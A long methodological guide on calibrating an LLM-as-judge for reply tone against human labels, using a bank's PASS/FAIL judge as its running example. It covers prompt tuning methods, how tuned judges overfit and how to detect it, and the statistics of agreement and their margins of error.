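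Before changing the prompt, the team should check that the label is right. In Granqvist and colleagues' study, the judge was stricter than the experts about completeness on seven answers. It marked down four of them for leaving a column out of a table. For two of those four, an expert noted the same omission in the written reason but still graded the answer complete. Someone had to decide whether the column mattered, because no change to the prompt could settle that.

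Google's 85% target covers all the labels together. SkillsMP sets separate targets of more than 90% for the PASSes and the FAILs, with a minimum of 80% on each. The judge that failed four good replies in ten would have missed that minimum. Google also suggests rescoring the judge on about ten random samples of 30 replies from the tuning set, with repeats allowed. If the scores vary widely, a few easy replies may have produced the original score. But the team has already tuned the judge on these replies, so testing for overfitting requires new ones.

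### Editing the rubric by hand

Most teams start by rewriting the rubric themselves, because it takes only time and they can read every change. According to hamel.dev, Honeycomb's judge exceeded 90% agreement with Carter after three revisions, on a set of queries about half of which were bad. The guide doesn't report a held-out test, so some of that agreement may have come from fitting the examples.

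In a more careful measurement, *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) compared a short rubric with the longer guideline that human annotators had used, on 1,941 held-out replies from shopping chatbots. For Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, the longer guideline raised agreement with people on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. All four models improved on toxicity, but the guideline had mixed effects on bias and on personalisation.

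Much of the gain on toxicity came from the judges using the scale properly. With the short rubric, Qwen gave most replies a 1 or a 2 out of 5, and one Llama model partly reversed the scale, perhaps because a score of 5 for "toxicity" meant that the reply was not toxic. A PASS/FAIL judge is less likely to misuse its scale in these ways, so the bank shouldn't expect such a large gain from a longer rubric.

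### Adding labelled examples to the prompt

Adding labelled examples to the prompt shows the judge how people applied the rubric, and the rubric's wording stays the same. Granqvist and colleagues gave a program 20 labelled answers, and it put eight of them into the prompt. On ten held-out answers, average agreement with the experts rose from 0.80 to 0.86, with half credit for a near miss. This gain is small. The ten answers had four grades each, and the improvement amounts to five of those 40 grades gaining half a credit. The researchers had also used the same ten answers to help choose the model.

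Older models benefited less. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, added one agreed example for each possible grade. Average agreement rose by about 1% for two models from 2023 and 2024 and fell by 1.4% for a third. One example per grade can't show where the boundary between two grades lies, which matters most for tone. The bank would probably learn more from pairs of similar replies that fall on either side of that boundary.

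### Searching for a better prompt automatically

In automatic prompt search, a program tries new prompts and keeps those that match the labels better. GEPA, a widely used method, has a language model study a prompt's mistakes and propose a rewrite. It also keeps a pool of prompts that each do well on different examples. SIMBA works on small random batches and focuses on the examples where the outputs vary most.

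*SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has an agent tune the prompt. The agent can test the current prompt, write Python code to analyse the errors, replace the prompt, or stop. If a new prompt scores worse on the validation set, the program returns to the best one so far.

The comparison used a public task, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request. The starting prompt had a kappa of 0.79 on about 231 held-out messages. GEPA raised it to 0.82 and SPEAR to 0.93, averaged over three runs each. SIMBA wasn't tested. SPEAR gained by tabulating which kinds of request the model confused, such as asking whether a card has arrived and asking when it will, and rewriting the definitions. A PASS/FAIL judge has only two grades to confuse, so the bank may benefit less.

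Lu and colleagues also tuned real judges at LinkedIn, where they work. For the judge that checked whether a recruiting assistant had recorded a job's location correctly, SPEAR reached an average kappa of 0.48 over seven runs, against 0.26 for GEPA. These scores came from the same examples used to choose the prompts. On held-out examples, SPEAR still came first on two of three criteria. On the third, the type of employment, its kappa fell from 0.82 on the tuning examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, where GEPA scored 0.69.

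While tuning the judge of job locations, the agent also found that some labels contradicted the written rule. People had passed records that asked for candidates within commuting distance of "US/EMEA", which covers several continents. Prompt search can change only the prompt, so a person has to decide whether to correct the labels instead. hamel.dev therefore tells teams to read some disagreements by hand before they run GEPA. Its older guide said that Husain hadn't had much luck with such tools.

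Databricks offers prompt search as a product. According to its documentation, prompt search improves agreement with people by 30 to 50% and needs at least 10 labelled examples, preferably 50 to 100. The documentation doesn't explain how Databricks measured the improvement, so the bank would have to measure the gain on its own held-out set.

### Fitting a small statistical model to the grades

A team can also leave the prompt unchanged and correct the judge's grades afterwards. In the simplest version, van den Burg and colleagues used labelled examples to learn which human grade usually corresponds to each of the judge's grades. If a judge assigns "non-serious" whenever a nurse would assign "not medical", the method replaces "non-serious" with "not medical". On held-out examples, it improved agreement by an average of 142% across 29 tasks and three models. For most tasks, they fitted the correction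 on 100 examples and tested it on 300 others.

That average overstates the method's benefit, because agreement on a few tasks began close to zero. For all three models, agreement on the fluency of summaries rose from 3–5% to about 80%. The models are quite different but ended up within a point of each other, so the correction may simply have chosen the most common human grade nearly every time. The method is useless for a PASS/FAIL judge, because it can only keep the two grades, swap them, or give every reply the same one.

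Rescaling can also make a judge's scores worse when human labels are scarce. In a held-out test in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), it did so with fewer than about 40 to 80 labels. Putting examples in the prompt worked better than rescaling at every number of labels tested, but the scores still correlated with people's at only 0.18.

In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the statistical model more information about each item. Their judge reads the item once and scores it on several parts of a fixed rubric. A small model, fitted to human labels, then combines the sub-scores into a final grade. The bank's judge could score each reply for warmth, plainness and gushing, and the fitted model might show that the staff forgive a little stiffness but almost never forgive gushing. People often can't state such weights, but a model can estimate them from their labels.

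On the chatbot comparisons from Zheng and colleagues' study, SAJA raised F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 78% to 86%. The paper's abstract doesn't state whether the 86% comes from held-out comparisons, and a fitted model tends to score higher on the examples used to fit it than on new ones. On summaries, using several sub-scores instead of one raised the correlation with people's judgements from 0.60 to 0.74. However, no set of weights can fix bad sub-scores, such as those from a judge that can't recognise coldness. Similarly, the older models in the empathy study mostly couldn't recognise dismissiveness.

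### Learning a soft prompt

A soft prompt is a short series of vectors of numbers placed before the ordinary text. The vectors take up positions in the input, as words do, but don't correspond to any actual words. Training adjusts the vectors, but not the model itself, until the model's grades match the labels.

Janusko and colleagues trained 32 such vectors for each combination of four small open models and three criteria, using 9,615 labelled replies. In all 12 combinations, agreement with people was higher than for the same model with the short rubric. On bias, the smallest model's agreement rose from −0.76 to 0.75. They kept the test replies out of training, but they tried two ways of starting the training and reported whichever did better on those replies, so the figures are slightly too high. The gains mostly held up when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

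With soft prompts, Qwen 3.5 9B matched human labels more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra on all three criteria. The comparison gives Qwen an advantage because the two hosted models had only the short rubric and no tuning.

Nobody can read a soft prompt, so it could encode a rule such as "FAIL any reply with an exclamation mark" without anyone noticing. In a written rubric, a colleague could spot that line and object. Qwen 3.5 9B graded just as well without the written rubric, so the soft prompt had evidently replaced it. Training a soft prompt also requires direct access to the model, which companies that sell access over the internet don't normally give, and this study used 32 times as many labels as the bank has.

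## How a tuned judge overfits, and how to tell

Suppose the bank's judge matched 75% of the tuning labels with its first prompt and matches 90% after two weeks of revisions. Some of that gain is probably real, but some may come from choosing a prompt that scored well by chance, fitting wrong labels, or adding rules that work only on the replies the team has read. That part of the gain will disappear when the judge grades new replies.

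### Choosing a lucky prompt

A prompt's score on a small tuning set depends partly on which replies happen to be in it. A prompt that would match the labels on 75% of replies in the long run will match 22 or 23 out of 30 on average, but about 10% of the time it will match at least 26. That is 87%, enough to pass Google's 85% target.

Suppose the team tries 20 prompts, each of which would match 75% in the long run. Each has about a 0.902 chance of scoring below 26. If their scores are independent, the chance that all 20 score below 26 is 0.902²⁰, or about 0.13. So the best prompt reaches the target about 87% of the time, even though all 20 are equally good. The best score averages 89%.

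Real revisions aren't independent, because two prompts that differ by one line give most replies the same grade. Twenty versions of one prompt therefore offer fewer separate chances of a lucky score than 20 independent prompts, so the true figure for a team that edits one prompt is lower than 87%. More labels also make a lucky score much less likely. On the bank's 100 tuning replies, a 75% prompt reaches 85% only about 1% of the time, and the best of 20 independent prompts does so about 20% of the time.

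Hu and Tang (2026) measured the size of this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They had language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time. A program kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instructions on a fixed set of items. The researchers then scored the final instructions on 600 other items. The final score on the fixed set was 13 to 20 points higher than on the 600 when the set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

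The models sorted questions and bank customers' requests and solved maths problems, so this doesn't measure judges. It does isolate the effect of selection, because the failures the models saw came from a separate pool. The bank's team reads the judge's mistakes on the same replies it uses for scoring, which should inflate the score further.

Luck makes up more of the apparent gain when the prompt is already decent. Hu and Tang also started GEPA, the automatic search method, from a strong prompt and gave it 16 validation items. The reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The bank will probably be in a similar position after its first few revisions, when it has fixed the obvious problems but luck can still inflate the apparent gain just as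 much.

A small development set can also hide a real difference between prompts. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), a paper on checking whether a source supports a claim, two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by eight percentage points on 120 held-out examples.

### Fitting wrong labels

Suppose two people separately give each reply one of two grades, and each person is wrong with probability *e*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *e*)² + *e*². If they agree on 82% of replies, *e* is 0.10, since 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A judge that graded every reply correctly would then match either person's labels only about 90% of the time.

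A score well above 90% is therefore a warning sign. If the bank's judge matches 97 of 100 labels from one of these people, it has probably reproduced some of that person's mistakes, because a perfect judge would match that many less than 1% of the time. A high score on a smaller set is much weaker evidence of this, because a perfect judge would match at least 29 of 30 labels about 18% of the time.

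Ordinary tuning can easily make a judge overfit. Suppose a tired labeller fails the reply "Your new card is on its way!", which the bank would normally consider fine. The judge passes it, so the team sees a disagreement and adds a rule to fail replies that sound like advertising. The judge now matches the label, but it will also fail similar good replies.

The warning level depends on how the team made its labels. If three people each err independently on 10% of replies and the team uses the majority label, that label is wrong only when at least two of them err. The probability of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%, so a perfect judge would match about 97% of the labels.

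These calculations assume that people's mistakes are independent and equally common, which is doubtful for tone. Three busy labellers may all miss the same cold phrase and so agree on the wrong label. And when two labellers have different tastes, there may be no correct label. The 90% figure is useful for deciding when to be suspicious, but it isn't a hard limit on how well a judge can do.

### Writing rules that are too narrow

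The rule about exclamation marks, like the banned phrases that Google warns against, fits the replies the team has seen better than it fits the criterion. Automatic search can also produce such rules. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines a high-scoring prompt for a set of logic puzzles. One section instructed the model never to answer "unknown", although this was the correct answer to some puzzles, if the rarest. The instruction was wrong, but it raised the score because the model otherwise tended to give up early and answer "unknown" too often.

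The prompt also did well on test puzzles, presumably because "unknown" was rare there too. A held-out set can miss this kind of overfitting when its labels are skewed the same way as the tuning set's. If 95% of the bank's replies are good, the rule "when in doubt, PASS" will look helpful on any random sample of them, even though it doesn't help the judge assess tone.

Worked examples can have a similar effect without anybody writing a rule. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to judge whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They put four graded examples in the judge's prompt and varied how many of the four were accepted answers. For each of two datasets, the judge graded the same 200 answers with every mix of examples.

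| Examples in the prompt | Judge's acceptance rate, first dataset (people: 56.5%) | Judge's acceptance rate, second dataset (people: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 accepted, 3 rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 accepted, 2 rejected (two versions) | 55.0% and 55.5% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| 3 accepted, 1 rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Showing the judge mostly accepted examples made it far too lenient, but showing it mostly rejected examples didn't make it too strict. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already leaned towards accepting answers, so accepted examples strengthened that tendency while rejected ones only offset it. They didn't record the model's underlying probabilities, which would have let them test this explanation.

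Raw agreement would not have revealed the problem, which shows only in separate counts of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. On the first dataset, the lenient judge matched people on 63.5% of the answers, while the other three versions matched them on 59% to 68.5%. But the lenient judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, whereas the judge with mostly rejected examples wrongly accepted 33 and wrongly rejected 30.

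The study had only one set of examples for each skew, and the set with mostly accepted answers also covered a different mix of question types. The judge agreed poorly with people whichever set of examples it was given, with kappas between 0.17 and 0.36. A current model may be less easily swayed, but balancing the examples takes almost no effort.

A change in the mix of grades can expose a prompt that has become too specialised. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly tuned judges of shopping chatbots on bias, toxicity and personalisation, then abruptly changed the mix of human scores in the incoming replies. One of their methods rewrites only the rubric. In runs that began with mostly low scores and used GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, one version of this method had 58% less error than the original prompt just before the change, but 12% more just after it. After further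 tuning, it ended the run with 25% less error than the original.

Other methods held up better. A combination of GEPA and a search for good examples was still 21% better than the original prompt just after the change. Kleinkop and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with specialisation to earlier replies but doesn't prove that overfitting caused it. These figures are medians of only three runs.

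### Why tone and style seem more exposed

Labels for tone are noisier than labels for most factual criteria, as the low agreement among the communication experts in the empathy study suggests. A team that tries to fix every disagreement will therefore write more rules to fit bad labels when it tunes a judge for tone. It also can't find those labels by checking a source, as it could if the judge and a labeller disagreed about an interest rate. When they disagree about whether a reply gushes, the team can only ask for another opinion.

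A judge tuned on one expert's labels can also overfit to that person's tastes. Suppose the bank's head of brand dislikes the word "absolutely" and fails nearly every reply that contains it. The judge can learn this habit from the tuning set, and it will still agree with the held-out labels because the same person labelled both sets. If the bank wants a standard that other staff would recognise, that held-out score is misleading.

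The replies also all come from the same assistant. If the bank's assistant opens half of its gushing replies with "What a great question", as it may, a judge that has learned only to fail replies with that phrase will do fairly well on every sample. If the bank then replaces the model behind the assistant, the new model may gush in other words, which the judge would miss.

This argument is mostly inference. No published study seems to have tuned one judge on tone and another on a checkable criterion, using the same number of labels, and compared how much each judge's agreement with human labels dropped on new items. The closest evidence is consistent with the argument but doesn't measure overfitting on tone.

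*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compares how well judges agree with people on different criteria, using the same five judges, three human raters and 1,182 answers in Indian languages for each. On whether an answer met the verifiable requirements of its task, the correlation between judges and people was 88% as high as the correlation between people. On linguistic acceptability, which is harder to verify and closer to style, it was 58% as high. This comparison involved no tuning.

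A separate experiment in the paper did train judges on human labels for the clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness of health advice. Before training, the judges' scores were only about a third as spread out as people's. Training made the spread almost the same but did little to improve agreement about which answers deserved high scores, as the correlation between the judges' scores and people's rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

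Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, compared the gains from prompt tuning with those expected from luck alone. They tested 36 prompts for recognising toxic comments and 33 for recognising contradictions between sentences. They mainly measured accuracy on the group of items the model handled worst, such as comments about one identity. On toxicity, the best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points, but luck alone would give the best of 36 prompts an average gain of 2.7 points. On contradictions, the best prompt gained 3.8 points, against 1.4 expected from luck.

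The results across all items show the same contrast. None of the toxicity prompts was significantly better than the starting prompt and five were significantly worse, while 15 of the contradiction prompts were significantly better. Judging toxicity is more subjective than judging whether two sentences contradict each other, so the contrast fits the argument about tone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and the study didn't test whether subjectivity caused the difference.

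Evidence also suggests that using a checkable criterion does little to prevent overfitting. The LinkedIn judge that did much worse on held-out examples was checking employment type, which is fairly factual. The best-documented case of a judge that seems to have overfitted also concerns facts.

### A judge that did much worse on new items

In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had language models turn short lists of facts, some of them deliberately false, into sentences in four languages. A judge scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. A faithful sentence expressed every fact on the list, true or false, and added nothing.

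The researchers labelled 540 sentences and used them to repeatedly revise the prompt for the judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. After freezing the prompt, they labelled another 108 sentences. They then ran the final prompt on both sets with DeepSeek and three other models, one of them at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning items | Weighted kappa, 108 held-out items | Exact matches, tuning | Exact matches, held-out |
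|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

DeepSeek's kappa fell by 0.205, while no other judge's fell by more than 0.021. If the new sentences had been harder, or their labels worse, the other judges should have done worse too, but they matched the human score exactly more often on the new sentences. Kochelka and colleagues take DeepSeek's fall as a sign of overfitting, which is the most natural reading because the team had revised the prompt in response to DeepSeek's mistakes.

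The held-out set has only 108 sentences, however. DeepSeek's exact matches fell by 6.7 points, but a 95% interval for that fall runs from about −4 to +17 points, so it could be due to chance. The fall in kappa is more striking, but a few large errors can change weighted kappa a lot in a set this small. Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, because DeepSeek's kappa was 0.59 and 0.57 when the researchers ran it twice with the same prompt on the 540 sentences.

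DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning set, and a weak judge may simply be more erratic on new material. The comparison includes only the final prompt, so it can't show whether tuning made DeepSeek better or worse.

Rules for particular cases can build up in a prompt, and this one has a rule for sentences that repeat the same clause at least ten times and another for names left in their original language. One of its eight worked examples explains why a sentence deserves full marks for naming a national park "the main railway station building in Prague". Another explains who is whose brother. Most of the examples seem to correct a judge that was too strict, and seven of the eight end in the top score. Given what Ahmad and colleagues found, that imbalance could make a judge lenient. Kimi scored the sentences higher than people did on average, but the study didn't test whether the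 examples were the reason.

The choice of judge changed the study's main result. Sentences based on false facts scored 0.18 points lower for faithfulness than sentences based on true ones with DeepSeek's grades, but only 0.05 points lower with Kimi's. If the researchers had kept the judge they tuned and skipped the held-out test, they would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

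### Why the usual checks often miss it

Bootstrapping, which means rescoring the judge on random samples of the tuning set, can't detect overfitting, though Google presents it as an initial check. A judge whose prompt listed the 30 tuning replies with their labels would match every label in every sample. Its score would never vary, so it would pass the check despite having learned nothing about tone.

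For a more ordinary judge, the variation between bootstrap samples also doesn't show whether the judge is overfitted. Any judge that matched 26 of 30 labels will have bootstrap scores with a standard deviation of about six percentage points, because the spread depends only on the share of matches and the sample size. Bootstrapping shows only how imprecise a score from 30 replies is.

The final exam on new replies is the right kind of test, but Google's 20 replies are too few. Suppose a judge matches 45 of 50 tuning labels and then 15 of 20 new ones, a fall from 90% to 75%. A rough 95% interval for the fall is:

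15 points ± 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about −6 to +36 points.

The judge may be slightly better on new replies than on old ones, or much worse. A pass at 85% on 20 labels isn't reliable either, since a judge that matches 75% of labels in the long run will match at least 17 of 20 about 23% of the time.

The bank's larger sets give a clearer result. A fall in agreement from 90 of 100 to 75 of 100 has an interval of about 5 to 25 points, which is enough to show that agreement is lower on the new replies. It doesn't show why, since the new replies might just be harder to grade.

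### Checks that tell more

**The bank should also run its original prompt on the held-out replies and compare it with the tuned prompt.** If both prompts do worse there than on the tuning set, the held-out replies are probably harder. If the tuned prompt beat the original by 15 points on the tuning set but beats it by only 2 on the held-out set, most of the gain was overfitting.

Both prompts grade the same replies, so only the replies they grade differently affect the comparison. Suppose that, of the 100 held-out replies, the tuned prompt alone is right on 12 and the original alone is right on 5. That is a gain of seven percentage points, but two equally good prompts would produce a split at least this uneven about 14% of the time.

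Hu and Tang tested this kind of comparison with 64 unused items. On average it removed the exaggeration from the reported gains, but a single estimate was still typically off by about six points. They calculate that reliably measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items.

TruLens' *From Judge Scores to Evidence*, a worked example from the maker of an evaluation tool, reports mixed results from tuning a rubric for judging whether summaries were relevant. The author rejected one version because it did worse on some measures in the validation set, then compared the final version with the original on 24 held-out summaries. The average error fell from 0.127 to 0.103 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the author split the scores into good and bad at 0.5, kappa fell from 0.83 to 0.66, because the new rubric wrongly accepted four summaries instead of two. With so few summaries, two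 extra mistakes were enough to make the tuned judge look clearly worse.

If the bank compares many prompts on the same replies, it also needs to know how large a gain luck would produce. Marchenko and Somov estimated this by bootstrapping. They resampled their test items thousands of times and calculated each prompt's gain over the starting prompt in every sample. They then subtracted the prompt's originally observed gain, so that no prompt had a real advantage left, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each sample. The average of those largest gains is the best prompt's expected gain from luck.

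**Keeping whole groups out of the tuning set can show whether the judge's rules are too narrow.** A random split tests the judge on more of the same material. The bank could instead hold out every reply about mortgages, or every reply from a different version of the assistant. A company that writes for several brands could hold out one brand, and a publisher could hold out some authors.

TruLens' example does this with news articles. The author put all 16 summaries of each article in the same set, so no article used for tuning appeared in the final test. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) also separates topics. Its 500 test tasks cover 254 topics, none of which appeared during tuning. Much of the improvement carried over to these tasks, where the tuned prompt raised the agent's score from 0.70 to 0.78. The gain was smaller than on the 24 validation tasks, and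 the paper attributes the difference to choosing a prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge.

A group can also be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to tuning. Mortgage replies may be hard for any judge of tone, so the bank should run the original prompt on them too.

To check for overfitting, the bank can ask somebody who had no part in the tuning to label the replies without seeing the earlier labels or the judge's grades. This works even on the old tuning replies, because the new person's mistakes are independent of the original labeller's. Suppose both labellers apply the same standard and each err on 10% of replies. A judge that has learned that standard would match the new labels on about 90% of replies, while a judge that had copied all the original labels, including the mistakes, would match on only about 82%.

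An eight-point gap is hard to detect with fewer than 100 replies, and real labellers also differ in taste. But when the judge and the newcomer disagree, the bank can check which of them the original labeller agreed with. If the judge and the original labeller keep failing replies for using the word "absolutely" and the newcomer never does, the bank has found a rule that it may or may not want.

**A team can test each rule by removing it from the prompt.** They run the judge on the validation set without that rule, then restore it before removing the next. A rule that improves agreement on the tuning set but not on the validation set is probably too narrow. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* uses this method to find the ban on "unknown". The researchers divided the prompt into eight sections and tested it without each section in turn. They also tested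 each section by itself, which helps when two rules cover the same cases and removing only one changes nothing.

Luck can mislead the team here too, because a rule that affects only three of the 100 validation replies can't change the score by more than three points. A team that deletes every rule with a slightly bad result is also tuning the judge on the validation set. So the team should also read each rule and ask whether somebody who knew the bank's tone of voice, but hadn't seen the tuning replies, would have written it. That person would probably have written "FAIL a cheerful sign-off after bad news", but wouldn't have written "FAIL any reply with an exclamation mark".

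If a check reveals overfitting, Google advises broadening the prompt, the rubric and the examples. Measuring the revised judge then requires new replies. In TruLens' example, the author saw one more possible improvement to the rubric after the final test, and left it for another round with new held-out summaries.

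## Measuring agreement and its margin of error

The bank now runs its tuned judge once on the 100 held-out replies, of which staff marked 30 FAIL and 70 PASS. The share of FAILs is far higher than the 5% in ordinary use because the bank deliberately looked for bad replies. The judge caught 21 of the 30 bad replies and wrongly failed 7 of the 70 good ones.

| | Judge says FAIL | Judge says PASS | Total |
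|---|---|---|---|
| People say FAIL | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| People say PASS | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

All the usual measures for PASS/FAIL grades are calculated from the four counts in the middle of this table. Two measures can still rank the same pair of judges in opposite orders, so the bank needs to know what each measure counts.

### The basic measures

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which the judge and the staff gave the same grade. Here it is (21 + 63) / 100, or 84%. A judge that passed everything would still match 70% of these labels.

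Kappa corrects for this by asking how often two raters would agree if each handed out grades at random, in the proportions they actually used. The staff failed 30% of the replies and the judge failed 28%. By chance, both would say FAIL on 0.30 × 0.28 = 8.4% of replies and both would say PASS on 0.70 × 0.72 = 50.4%, so chance agreement is 58.8%. Then:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.588) / (1 − 0.588) = 0.61

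The judge's agreement is 61% of the way from chance to perfect. For the judge that passes everything, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 70%, so its kappa is 0. *ragR* (2026), a paper on a software package for evaluating AI systems, points out that this happens whenever one rater uses only one label and the other uses both. If both raters give every item the same label, kappa is undefined.

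Neither figure shows which kind of mistake the judge makes. Recall on FAIL is the share of bad replies the judge catches, 21 / 30 = 0.70. Precision on FAIL is the share of its FAILs that people confirm, 21 / 28 = 0.75. The bank also needs recall on PASS, the share of good replies the judge passes, which is 63 / 70 = 0.90.

F1, which combines precision and recall, is 0.72 here. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) object in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 ignores true negatives, which in this example are the 63 good replies that the judge correctly passed. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on bad replies and the recall on good ones. It is 0.80 for this judge and would be 0.50 for a judge that passed everything.

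### How wide the margins are

The judge caught 21 of these 30 bad replies, but on another 30 it might have caught 18 or 24. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible long-run values for a share like this one. If *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of replies it comes from and *z* is 1.96, the 95% interval is:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

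With *p* = 0.70 and *n* = 30, this comes to (0.764 ± 0.176) / 1.128, or 0.52 to 0.83. The judge may therefore miss anywhere from one in six bad replies to nearly half of them.

The more familiar interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly when there are few examples or *p* is close to 0 or 1. If a judge caught 10 bad replies out of 10, this formula would give a range of 100% to 100%, with no margin of error. The Wilson interval would be 72% to 100%.

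Kappa needs a different formula because it isn't a simple share. Its standard error is well approximated by √(raw agreement × (1 − raw agreement) / *n*) / (1 − chance agreement). For the bank, this is 0.037 / 0.412, or 0.089. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the kappa of 0.61 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.79.

| Measure | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 84% | 76% to 90% |
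| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.79 |
| Recall on FAIL | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Recall on PASS | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
| Precision on FAIL | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.87 |

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many kinds of confidence interval on simulated data and on samples from real benchmarks. The Wilson interval was the best choice for a single pass rate measured on 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in almost all cases with fewer than 100 items.

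Arize, which sells evaluation software, recommends bootstrapping for kappa in its guide *How to measure human-LLM judge alignment*. Arawjo's tests covered averages and pass rates, so they don't directly contradict this. I still think a bootstrap interval for kappa from 100 replies is probably a little too narrow.

Practitioners' rules of thumb can be optimistic too. Andersson's *Calibration set size for LLM-as-judge* reports that 50 labels, split fairly evenly between two grades, usually give kappa a margin of error of plus or minus 0.10 to 0.15. By the formula above, a judge with 85% raw agreement on 50 such items has a margin of about 0.20. Raw agreement would have to be about 92% for the margin to fall to 0.15.

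Andersson is right about what limits precision, though. The margin on recall depends on the number of bad replies, and adding good ones does nothing for it. This is how the interval shrinks if the judge keeps catching 70%:

| FAILs in the held-out set | 95% interval for recall | Replies to label if 30% are FAILs | Replies to label if 5% are FAILs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.52 to 0.83 | 100 | 600 |
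| 50 | 0.56 to 0.81 | about 170 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.60 to 0.78 | about 330 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 0.63 to 0.76 | about 670 | 4,000 |
| 320 | 0.65 to 0.75 | about 1,070 | 6,400 |

Halving the interval takes roughly four times as many FAILs. The bank would have to label 2,000 randomly sampled replies from the assistant to bring the margin down to about nine points either way. Searching for bad replies to label would take much less work.

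All of these intervals assume that the replies are independent. If the 100 replies came from only 40 conversations, a judge that misread the customer's mood in one conversation might get every reply in it wrong, and the true margins would be wider. Arize advises resampling whole conversations in that case. Taking one reply from each conversation avoids the problem.

### What changes when FAILs are rare

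Suppose the judge catches 70% of bad replies and passes 90% of good ones in every test set. Its kappa still depends on the share of bad replies in the set. So does its score on AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed as an alternative to kappa.

| Share of FAILs | Raw agreement | Precision on FAIL | Kappa | AC1 | AC1 of a judge that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
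| 30% | 84% | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 89% | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

When 5% of replies are bad, raw agreement rises to 89%. But chance agreement is 83.3%, because two raters who both say PASS most of the time will usually agree by chance. The judge therefore gets only 5.7 of the 16.7 points available above chance, for a kappa of 0.34.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. I think the low kappa partly reflects a real problem for the bank, though many treat it as a measurement error. The precision column shows that the judge's FAILs are less often correct on ordinary replies. Among 1,000 such replies, the judge would fail 35 of the 50 bad ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, so nearly three-quarters of its FAILs would be false alarms. But the judge itself is no worse than before, and the bank can't compare a kappa from a set with 30% FAILs to one from a set with 5%.

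AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two grades, chance agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of FAILs across the two raters. In the bank's table *q* is 0.29, so chance agreement is 0.41 and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.73. This estimate never exceeds 0.5 and gets smaller as one grade becomes dominant, which keeps AC1 close to raw agreement.

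Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend using AC1 in all cases. Three raters in their study classified 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or whole communities, and agreed on 84% of them. AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was 0.04, with an interval from −1 to 1. Zec and colleagues regard the kappa as plainly wrong. However, one rater never used the "community" label and the other two used it four and six times, so the three never agreed that a trial randomised communities. If the purpose had been to find community-randomised trials, the AC1 of 0.88 would have been the misleading figure.

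A second example is closer to style. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two experts in tax law scored the form of 28 model-written summaries, meaning their coherence, readability and use of legal terms, on a five-point scale. The experts gave the same score to 22 summaries and differed by one point on the other six. AC2, the version of AC1 for scales, was 0.98, and kappa was −0.11. The averages imply that one expert gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two summaries a 4, and every other score was a 5. No summary got a 4 from both experts.

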